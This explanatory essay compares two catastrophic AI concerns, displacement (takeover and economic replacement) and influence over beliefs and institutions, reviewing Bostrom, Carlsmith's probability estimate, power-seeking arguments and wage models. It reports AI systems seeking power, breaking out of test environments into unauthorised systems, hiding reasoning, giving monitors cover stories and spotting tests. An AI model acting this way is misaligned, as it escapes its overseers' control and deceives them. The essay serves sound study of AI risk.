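# Two catastrophic concerns about advanced AI: displacement of humanity, and influence over human behaviour and institutions

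## The two concerns and how they differ

People who expect a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) do not all have the same one in mind. The displacement concern is that AI will dominate humanity, or replace it in the roles that give humans power. The influence concern is that AI will shape human beliefs, behaviour and institutions for the worse, regardless of how capable the systems are. A government worried about displacement will monitor the most capable systems in the world, while one worried about influence has more reason to monitor the systems with the most users, which may be quite ordinary.

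Displacement can happen in two ways. In a takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity against its will. In replacement, humans lose power because AI does their work better or more cheaply, which can happen without any AI system seeking power. Researchers call the loss gradual disempowerment when it happens slowly across the economy, the state and culture together.

Either concern could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, but neither has to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides such catastrophes into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may go on living, even prosperously, with no real say over where civilisation is heading. Both concerns could lead to permanent disempowerment. People might lose their say because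 machines hold the important posts, or because the people who still hold them no longer think for themselves.

Capability is what an AI system can do, as distinct from how widely people use it and what they permit it to do. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given time. A capability threshold is a level of ability below which a given harm cannot occur, or at which a safety rule begins to apply. Sienicki and Sienicki treat autonomy and access to the outside world as conditions separate from capability, and they note that fairly limited systems can be hard to control once they are deployed at scale or connected to important decisions.

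### One scenario of each

The best-known displacement story is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, retold in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Someone gives a machine far more intelligent than any human the job of making as many paperclips as possible. Removing people serves this goal because they might switch the machine off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain material it could use. The story depends on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, and on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. It also requires the machine to be capable enough to foresee the shutdown and defeat everyone who attempts it.

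Displacement would be less dramatic. For example, a ministry might find that AI drafts regulations better than its staff do, stop hiring, and twenty years later have no staff who can draft them.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the concern about influence with a scenario set in 2040. Forged video and machine-written falsehoods have polluted public information so badly that reasoned debate is nearly impossible. AI assistants, built into the recommender systems that choose what people see next, steadily push people's opinions and adjust to each person's responses. Each successful manipulation makes the next easier. Fakes imitate friends and relatives on private channels, so people can no longer check what is true by asking someone they trust, and constant surveillance teaches citizens to censor themselves. This part of the scenario doesn't require AI more intelligent than humans. But the scenario also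 includes engineered pathogens, attacks on power grids and the automation of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and these do much to turn a sick society into a collapsing one.

### What the AI does and what people lose

In the displacement scenarios, AI acts in people's place, either because it seizes decisions or because people hand them over. In the influence scenarios, people still act, but AI alters the information, habits of thought and official procedures that shape what they do. Displacement removes people from their positions, while influence leaves them formally in place but weakens the judgement they bring to the role. For example, machines could replace a parliament, or its members could go on voting but believe whatever their AI assistants tell them.

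The concerns also differ in how capable AI would have to be. A takeover would mean overcoming organised human resistance, so it presumably requires high capability. The capability needed to replace human workers varies by job, and replacement also depends on the AI's price. The dispute is over how much capability harmful influence requires, and the phrase "whatever their level of capability" can be read as giving more than one answer.

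The concerns also differ in whether people could undo the damage. After a successful takeover they probably could not, because they would no longer have the means. Replacement is easier to reverse at first. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating authority is not the same as losing it for good, since people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Opinions can also change back, and institutions can recover. The danger in each case is lock-in, a state of society that those who live in it can no longer reverse. With influence, the people who must notice the problem before it can be corrected are the ones whose judgement has changed.

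### Three readings of "regardless of capability"

A little algebra helps. Suppose the total harm from influence, *H*, is roughly the number of people reached, *N*, times the average effect on each of them, *e*, and that *e* may depend on the capability of the system, *c*:

*H* = *N* × *e*(*c*)

On the weakest reading, "regardless of capability" means that no minimum level of capability is needed, so *e*(*c*) is above zero even for crude systems. A single well-documented case of a crude system doing serious harm would nearly prove this claim.

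A much stronger reading is that more capability adds nothing, so *e*(*c*) is flat. Experimenters can test this directly by giving one group of people a weaker model and a comparable group a stronger one, then measuring each model's persuasive effect. This effect is the difference in opinion, usually in percentage points, between people exposed to persuasion and a control group. If the stronger model has a larger effect, *e*(*c*) is not flat, at least for persuasion.

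The claim could also mean that capability may well add to the harm, but differences in how widely systems are used (*N*) account for more of it than differences in capability (*c*). This is plausible because a system that moves opinion by one percentage point among 100 million people changes about a million minds, while a system ten times as persuasive that reaches one million people changes 100,000.

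More capable AI systems could be more dangerous even if weak ones already do harm, though writers on influence sometimes treat evidence of that harm as if it made capability irrelevant. Experiments on persuasion and studies of habits or institutions therefore have to be judged separately against the claim that weak systems can do harm and the claim that capability makes no difference, because the same result can support one and count against the other.

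The claim about wide use is the hardest to test because capability and reach tend to rise together, as people choose the better product. The formula is also too simple in two ways. First, it leaves out post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of data. Post-training can make a model more or less sycophantic, meaning prone to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, without much changing its capability. Second, some effects do not add up person by person. Homogenisation, the narrowing of differences between people's writing, ideas or judgements when they rely on the same systems, cannot happen to one user alone. It depends on *N* itself, so adding up the effects on individual users will understate the importance of wide use.

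### Other ways of dividing the risks

Displacement can be gradual, as when AI replaces humans over time, and influence can be quick. One convincing forgery of a president announcing a missile launch might do its damage in an hour. The two concerns therefore differ from sudden and gradual harm, the closest of the older distinctions that people often take them to rename. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, takes an existential catastrophe to be a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh contrasts this "decisive" view with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until some shock brings it down.

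The two concerns also don't divide into near-term and long-term harm, although much of the public argument has been framed that way. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to warn about AI, said in 2023 that his worries were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a critic of AI's social harms, and that hers were not "existentially serious". Bailey and Schneider describe the same split in *The real long-term dangers of AI*, with one camp accused of obsessing over killer robots to distract regulators from data privacy. The long-term danger they propose is harm to "our very freedom to think", which is a concern about influence. Replacement can begin as soon as a system is good enough for one job.

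Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed a more careful scheme in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They noted that analysts usually sorted AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses the technology unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in unintended ways. They added structural risk, where the technology changes people's surroundings and incentives in ways that lead to harm, even though the machines work as designed and no one misuses them. Their example is the European railways before 1914. The interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which on one contested account helped to start and widen the First World War.

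This scheme sorts harms by cause, while displacement and influence differ in what people lose, so either can arise from any of the three causes. A takeover might begin with a badly specified goal (accident), a general who wants a loyal machine army (misuse), or rival states that each give AI control of weapons for fear the other will (structure). Influence can occur when a chatbot trained to please ends up feeding a user's delusions (accident), when someone uses AI to spread propaganda (misuse), or when a newspaper lays off its reporters because AI summaries have taken its readers (structure).

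Real events seldom fit a single category. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars. At the time, a new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

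The table gives the typical place of four harms on all these lines. Exceptions exist for most of the entries.

| | Takeover | Replacement | Mass persuasion | Institutional decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Displacement | Displacement | Influence | Influence |
| What the AI does | Seizes control | Does people's work | Changes beliefs | Erodes trust, skill and procedure |
| What humans lose | Control, perhaps their lives | Bargaining power | Independent judgement | The means to govern themselves well |
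| Capability needed | Very high | Enough for each role | Disputed, perhaps low | Disputed, perhaps low |
| Can people undo it? | Probably not | While skills and authority last | Often, if they notice | Slowly |
| Pace | Usually sudden | Gradual | Either | Gradual |
| Onset | Later | Job by job | Near-term | Near-term |
| Usual cause | Accident or misuse | Structure | Misuse or structure | Structure |

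The field has not settled on this division, as the largest catalogue of AI risks shows. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorts them by cause and kind of harm. It has no separate heading for the influence concern, but lists the loss of a shared reality under misinformation, influence at scale under malicious use, and overreliance under human-computer interaction. Its entry "Loss of human agency and autonomy" combines displacement and influence, covering both people who hand key decisions to AI and people whose minds weaken from doing so.

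### Where the concerns come from

The displacement concern predates the computer. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the novelist Samuel Butler, signed Cellarius. Butler argued that humans were creating their own successors and would one day be to the machines what the horse and the dog are to man. It is hard to tell how serious he was, since the letter also considers courtship between steam engines. His machines treat people kindly rather than conquering them, because they need people to feed and repair them. He described people becoming more dependent on machines every day, which is closer to replacement than to takeover and slightly resembles the influence concern. He recommended destroying every machine at once and made an early argument about lock-in, saying that if this was already impossible, human servitude had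 begun.

Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon*. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, had the novel in mind when he discussed the question in a lecture around 1951. He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form it still has. Good, a statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it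 was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the paper as a warning tend to leave out its opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. But he also allowed that machines might replace people and that the human race might "become redundant".

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the influence concern its classic statement in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). In the edition he revised in 1954, he answered a French friar, Père Dubarle, who had imagined a *machine à gouverner* (governing machine) that would gather data on markets and average human psychology and make the state the best-informed player in every game. Dubarle thought such a system could be stable if a skilled player exploited the ignorance of the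 masses. Wiener did not fear that the machine would take over, because it was far too crude to act on its own. For him, the "real danger" was that one person or a group would use such machines to tighten their grip on everyone else. He added that leaders might do the same without machines, through political techniques as indifferent to people as if somebody had designed them mechanically.

In that passage, Wiener held that human variety protected people from domination by machines, because the machines of his day could not take it into account. He thought machines could dominate only a society in which differences between individuals had vanished. If so, making people more alike would lower the capability that machines need to displace them. Wiener was also reassured by how crude the machines were, but this did not last long. By the time of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*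 (Wiener, 1960), programs that learned draughts could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He now warned that as machines grew more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level, the dominance Butler had foreseen was coming "nearer and nearer". Speed alone also worried him, because a machine no cleverer than its operators could still finish a job before they understood what it was doing. Wiener, who had made the classic argument about influence, thus came to worry about displacement as machines became more capable. This was a few years before ELIZA, a very simple conversation program, showed how readily people confide in a machine.

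### Who holds them now

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy both hold the displacement concern. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes the problem as keeping "absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". Yampolskiy thinks nobody can solve it permanently, because a safety guarantee would require enormously complex, self-modifying software to stay free of bugs for a century or more.

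The 2023 Scientific American essay *AI Is an Existential Threat*, by an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, concerns influence. It argued that people who leave their daily judgements to algorithms gradually lose the capacity to judge. The ethicist expected the human species to survive, and used "existential" in the philosophical sense, for a threat to what people take being human to mean. The essay also dismissed takeover because AI could only execute specific tasks and could not plan. This is no longer true, but the argument about judgement does not depend on it. Bailey and Schneider's concern is also about influence.

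Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, doubts both concerns. He expects gradual development to keep powerful systems manageable, and he expects personal AI assistants to block persuasion by machines much as spam filters block junk mail.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast, including LeCun and Yampolskiy. It pairs optimistic with pessimistic conclusions and looks for the premises on which each pair splits. On existential risk, the two conclusions directly contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, and the splits came mostly from forecasts and beliefs about causes. On AI and human relationships, only about 26% did, and values and definitions played a much larger part. In one such pair, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, cited measured falls in loneliness.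 The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman disputed whether comfort from an artificial partner is what people want when they want company, but he did not dispute the measurements.

Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and companionship is only a small part of the influence concern, but the finding fits the definitions. Whether AI can overpower or outcompete people is a factual question, so better evidence should narrow the dispute. The influence concern also depends on what counts as "for the worse", which is partly a value judgement. Two readers can accept a study showing that people who use AI write more alike, or change their minds more often, and still disagree about whether that is bad.

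## How AI could take power from humanity

The argument that AI could take over has four steps. Companies build AI systems that plan well and can act on their plans. Some of these systems end up with goals that differ from the ones their developers intended. A system can reach most goals more easily if it has more resources and stays switched on, so these systems try to gain resources and prevent shutdown. If the systems are capable enough, people's attempts to stop them fail.

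Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why AI taking power from humanity would differ from other industrial accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but an AI system that needed power for its goals would work against the clean-up, perhaps with more intelligence than the people doing it. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and critics still treat it as a leading statement of the argument.

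### From a wrong goal to real power

Developers shape most of a modern system's goals by rewarding the behaviour they want during training, rather than by writing the goals by hand, and the reward can fail to match what they meant. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Another agent, which learned to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

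These mistakes are harmless, and Thorstad thinks they are poor evidence for a catastrophe. An AI is misaligned if its goals are not the ones people want it to have, so even one that cared slightly too much about green tea would count. The takeover argument requires a system whose goals are so far off that it would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to achieve them. Thorstad doubts that errors of this size will persist in systems that understand language. He tested GPT-4o, by then an old model, on Russell's example of a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

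That test shows only that the model knows what people would find monstrous. A system can know this without caring about it, and Thorstad himself says that a system trying to disempower people would be unlikely to announce its plans.

A program with a bad goal would still need a way to act on it, and Carlsmith lists several. It could earn or steal money and pay people to work for it, or it could deceive and blackmail them. It could take control of factories, power grids and weapons, which is easier when they run without staff. It could manipulate political debate or weaken institutions, so influence can be a means of takeover. Copies of one system might also coordinate better than human groups. Much of this could be peaceful, since a system can gain considerable power by selling things people want.

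### What the orthogonality thesis shows

The middle of the argument rests on the same two theses as the paperclip story. Bostrom stated both in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and by a final goal he meant something an agent wants for its own sake. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may well be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, for instance at getting his dental appointments moved to Tuesdays.

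The thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom added in a footnote that the thesis does not mean it would be easy to give a superintelligent system any chosen goal. The thesis also gives no probability that a real system will have a dangerous goal. Intelligence and good values could be separable in principle and still usually occur together in the systems people build, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers.

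The thesis is a reason to doubt a popular reassurance, made by Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. Carlsmith's counterexample is a system whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing without changing that goal. Franzen's better argument is that people would have other powerful AI systems on their side, but this only helps if developers can give at least some of those systems the right goals.

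Some critics deny that intelligence can be separated from goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence comes with values built in, as what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This seems right about organisms, but those values are the organism's own. A machine that resembled organisms in this way would care about its own survival, so the argument offers little reassurance about AI.

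The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a machine could become superhuman relies on general intelligence, while the claim that it could have any goal treats intelligence only as skill at finding means to an end. A generally intelligent machine, they argue, might reconsider its goals. Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the argument is still worth taking seriously, but concedes that some questions stay open if there are objective moral truths for a machine to discover.

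### Why different goals might lead to power

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because those goals are useful for most final goals. The intermediate goals he proposed are self-preservation, acquiring resources, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, and developing better technology. He allowed for exceptions, since a program that can copy itself may not try to protect every copy, and an agent might change its own final goals to become a more trustworthy partner.

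Thorstad's main criticism is that the thesis conflates three claims of very different strength: that power may be useful for an agent's goals, that the agent may pursue power, and that it may pursue so much power that humanity permanently loses its own. He points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The takeover argument depends on the third claim, but most of its defenders have argued only that power is useful.

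Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, defines the power an agent has in a state *s* as

*Power*(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × *E*[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in that state, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from there onwards. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and *E* is the average over all the goals the agent might have. A state therefore gives an agent a lot of power if it is a good starting point for many goals. Turner and colleagues considered two states where the futures available from the first include a copy of those available from the second. They proved that at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states give the first state more power than the second as give it less.

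In a simplified case, shutting down an agent leads to one final state, while staying on lets it choose among nine others. If every ranking of the ten states is equally likely, shutdown ranks first one time in ten. The other nine times, the agent does better by staying on.

Thorstad objects by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can wander forever counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting implies that most agents will choose to go there, which would make the danger easy to fix. If a sensible agent would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. He adds that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would have done if those values were shuffled. Training is also nothing like a random draw from all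 possible goals, though this doesn't mean that the goals it produces are safe.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis. Using decision trees in place of Turner's model, Tarsney finds that power does help with most goals, but that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing its goal. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that can choose any outcome will do at least as well as it would in any other position, whatever its goal. The argument is therefore stronger for more capable systems and supports few predictions about weak systems that could never come close to such power.

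We don't yet know how strong the pull would be. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires would bias an agent towards certain choices but not guarantee any. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a version of convergence, concedes that knowing the direction of the pull but not its size is enough to identify an incentive, but not to predict what an agent will do.

### Carlsmith's calculation

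Carlsmith estimated the probability that all the premises of his argument would come true by 2070, giving each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The premises concern what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it models the world accurately enough to predict what it would gain from power over people.

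| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
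| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, but optimistic inputs lowered it to about 1% and pessimistic inputs raised it to about 40%. Carlsmith did not claim much precision, and admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives only the new total.

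Premise 5 is that the harm would grow from a trillion dollars in damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, to the end of human control. Carlsmith gave this less than even odds because people respond to disasters by recalling products, passing laws and signing treaties. After several nuclear accidents, for example, countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power. He thought such responses could fail if capabilities rose too fast for anyone to learn from the early accidents, or if careful developers fell behind careless ones. They could also fail if systems behaved well for years and acted against people only once resistance was weak.

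Premise 1 is about capability, premise 2 depends on how useful capable planners are, and premise 5 depends partly on whether they can defeat organised resistance. The other premises are mostly about goals, testing, developers' choices, and what would count as a catastrophe. If premise 1 is certain, the product rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. It rises to 9.9% if premise 2 is also certain, and to 24.7% if premise 5 is as well. So on Carlsmith's figures, even if AI were sure to be capable enough to win, there would be about a three in four chance of avoiding catastrophe, almost entirely because developers might build safe systems or keep unsafe ones from doing serious harm.

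This exercise holds premises 3 and 4 constant, although capability probably affects them too. A more capable system might understand its instructions better, or it might be better at passing tests it should fail.

Many people distrust the method because multiplying the premises' probabilities pushes the answer down. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%, so an author can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough premises. Carlsmith acknowledged this, and also noted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, for example if someone built an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He therefore called his result a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two.

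*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Carlsmith's framing biases everyone towards low estimates of the risk. Carlsmith asked what must go wrong for a catastrophe to occur, while Eli preferred to ask what it would take to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. Under Eli's framing, if safety needs four things to go right, each with a probability of 90%, the chance of getting all four is only 66%. Eli compared this complaint to one by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who thought it more natural to see the risk as many separate routes to the same disaster.

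Carlsmith had earlier told another critic, in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that failing to break a claim into steps can hide how many conditions must hold for it to be true. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. But he had deliberately kept his answers consistent across versions, so their agreement does little to confirm the estimate. The 5% is best read as his estimate for one route. He left out people using AI to seize power for themselves, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that misuse, organisational failure and competition between developers each need a separate analysis, because multiplying one set of probabilities can't cover them all.

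### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the AI industry after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accepted their safety work was real but thought it inadequate given the pressure on it. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Carlsmith had a similar fear when he gave premise 4 a probability of 65%. He expected less responsible developers to take risks and others to follow so as not to be left behind.

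Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on giving AI the right goals) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Hubinger's number is similar to Carlsmith's revised one but far more alarming, because it is for extinction within ten years, while Carlsmith's covers any permanent disempowerment within 48. But Hubinger's post offered a personal estimate, whereas Carlsmith set out premises, so a sceptic can see which ones to dispute.

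Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,300 people, dated 9 September, in which 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI.

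The fears had spread further by November. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a cover story. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

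Outsiders cannot test unreleased models, so they must take much of this on trust. People who work on AI safety are also more worried than most to begin with, as Carlsmith said of his own friends and colleagues. Sceptics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. That might explain a press release, but Coxon was leaving the industry, and it's hard to see what he gained by promoting it.

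The reports are most useful as evidence about premise 3. Carlsmith gave it only 40% partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before a system was deployed, unless the system deceived its testers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. If the strongest models also disguise their reasoning, Carlsmith's figure looks too low. The companies' hesitation to release these models is some evidence against premise 4, since that kind of caution would keep it from coming true. But the companies can still use the models themselves, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

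### Can present methods produce such a system?

The day after the Anthropic employees' posts, the computer scientist Cal Newport denied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that either company could build what its staff feared. He argued that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He dismissed the hope that models will work out the rest by improving themselves as a "trope" that futurists have repeated since the 1960s, when Good proposed it. He blamed the summer's break-ins on negligence, saying that OpenAI had taken a common kind of AI agent, removed its restrictions and released it into a poorly secured environment to do well on a hacking test. Newport expects more "cyber mayhem" of this sort but no catastrophe.

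Later events have weakened the technical half of this view. Within about two months, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. That is still not superintelligence, and Mills reports that the internal models do not yet far surpass humans in virtually every field. But Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and a system could do that and still be poor at many others.

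Newport's charge of negligence may be fair, but it does little to weaken the takeover argument, which assumes that some developers will be careless under competitive pressure. He also says that millions of software developers use AI agents every day with minimal issues. This is a good reason to think the agents are mostly harmless at present. Their wide use is also strong evidence for premise 2, which Carlsmith doubted because he thought the economy might find little use for systems that plan.

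### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may become very capable but argue that capability is not the same as power. A system has power when it can change the world around it, which depends on what people connect it to and let it do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the products built on it and from the slow process of people adopting and adapting to those products. He stresses the "big gap between models and products". On this view, a remarkable test score does not give an AI control of anything, and people can decide at each stage what to permit. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise include persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards among the conditions for an autonomous catastrophe.

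One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Slow early adoption could still be followed by very fast change.

A more direct reply is that the gap protects people only from systems that stay within the access they are given. Electricity spread slowly because somebody had to wire each factory, but an AI agent that can break into computers or hire people online can gain access that nobody gave it. The incidents of summer 2026 show this happening on a small scale. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for power that lies outside computers. Carlsmith concedes that even a very clever system may need laboratories, workers and a lot of time to develop new technology, and that its chance of getting rich depends on where it starts and who competes with it. But he notes that much more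 of the world's infrastructure may run without human labour by the time people are building APS systems. If a company automates a factory or a power grid to save money, any system that later breaks into it can control more of it.

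## How AI could make humans unnecessary

Automating a power grid can reduce people's influence even if no AI system ever breaks into it. Workers who run a grid can go on strike, so their employer has to listen to them. Once the grid runs without them, the employer can ignore them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base the best-known argument about replacement on losses of this kind. They think economies and governments serve people's interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because institutions have always needed people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

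If AI can do people's work more cheaply, institutions lose one reason to look after them, and competition makes it hard for anyone to keep relying on people. A company that requires a person to approve every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy an AI system as often as its computers allow. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Leaders who want to keep people in charge may therefore lose to leaders who don't care. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power and every one does exactly what its owner asks. If developers could reliably give AI the right goals, Carlsmith's argument would fail, but this one might still hold.

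Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people stay rich, or get richer, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the severe one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is booming.

### What an hour of work is worth

Suppose an AI system can match an hour of someone's work for $5. An employer then has no reason to pay that person more than $5 an hour. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, imagine a system that does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, or $5 an hour for 2,000 hours of work. They put the saving at 80% or more, which means the employee cost at least $25 an hour. If the AI's price later drops to $1 an hour, the most the person can earn in that job drops to $1 too. The person's wage may have to be even lower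 than the AI's price, because employers pay social security contributions on people and not on software. A minimum wage would stop the pay from falling that far, but the employer would then use the AI instead.

The result changes when human and machine work complement each other, meaning more of one makes the other more valuable. Say a firm sells reports for $100 each, and every report takes an hour of research and an hour of checking. An hour of AI costs $5, and the firm has no other expenses.

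| What the AI can do | Human hours per report | Most the firm can pay per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Neither task | 2 | $50 |
| Research only | 1 | $95 |
| Both tasks | None needed | $5 |

When the AI takes over the research, an hour of checking becomes worth almost twice as much as before. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because firms would produce more reports and the price would drop. At $55 a report, an hour of checking would again be worth $50. But once the AI can also do the checking, hiring a person for an hour saves the firm only the $5 it would have spent on the AI.

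Automation can raise wages for years and then make them collapse. Kulveit and colleagues show this in a simple model of a whole economy, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which the collapse comes before AI has taken over the last tasks. One likely reason is that workers who lose their tasks crowd into the few that remain. Drago and Laine mention another version in which AI never learns some of the tasks, and wages drop sharply but later recover. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether some paid work will always need a human. Kulveit and colleagues doubt it. Calculators did arithmetic, but people still had to decide what to calculate. AI is learning to do both, including the more complex work that displaced workers used to move into.

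Economists' standard reply is that comparative advantage lets people find work even if machines are better at everything. For example, a law firm might have a single AI system that earns $200 an hour drafting contracts. The firm also has letters to answer, which the AI can do twice as fast as a person. Each hour a person spends answering letters frees half an hour of the AI's time, worth $100, so the firm should hire the person and could pay them well.

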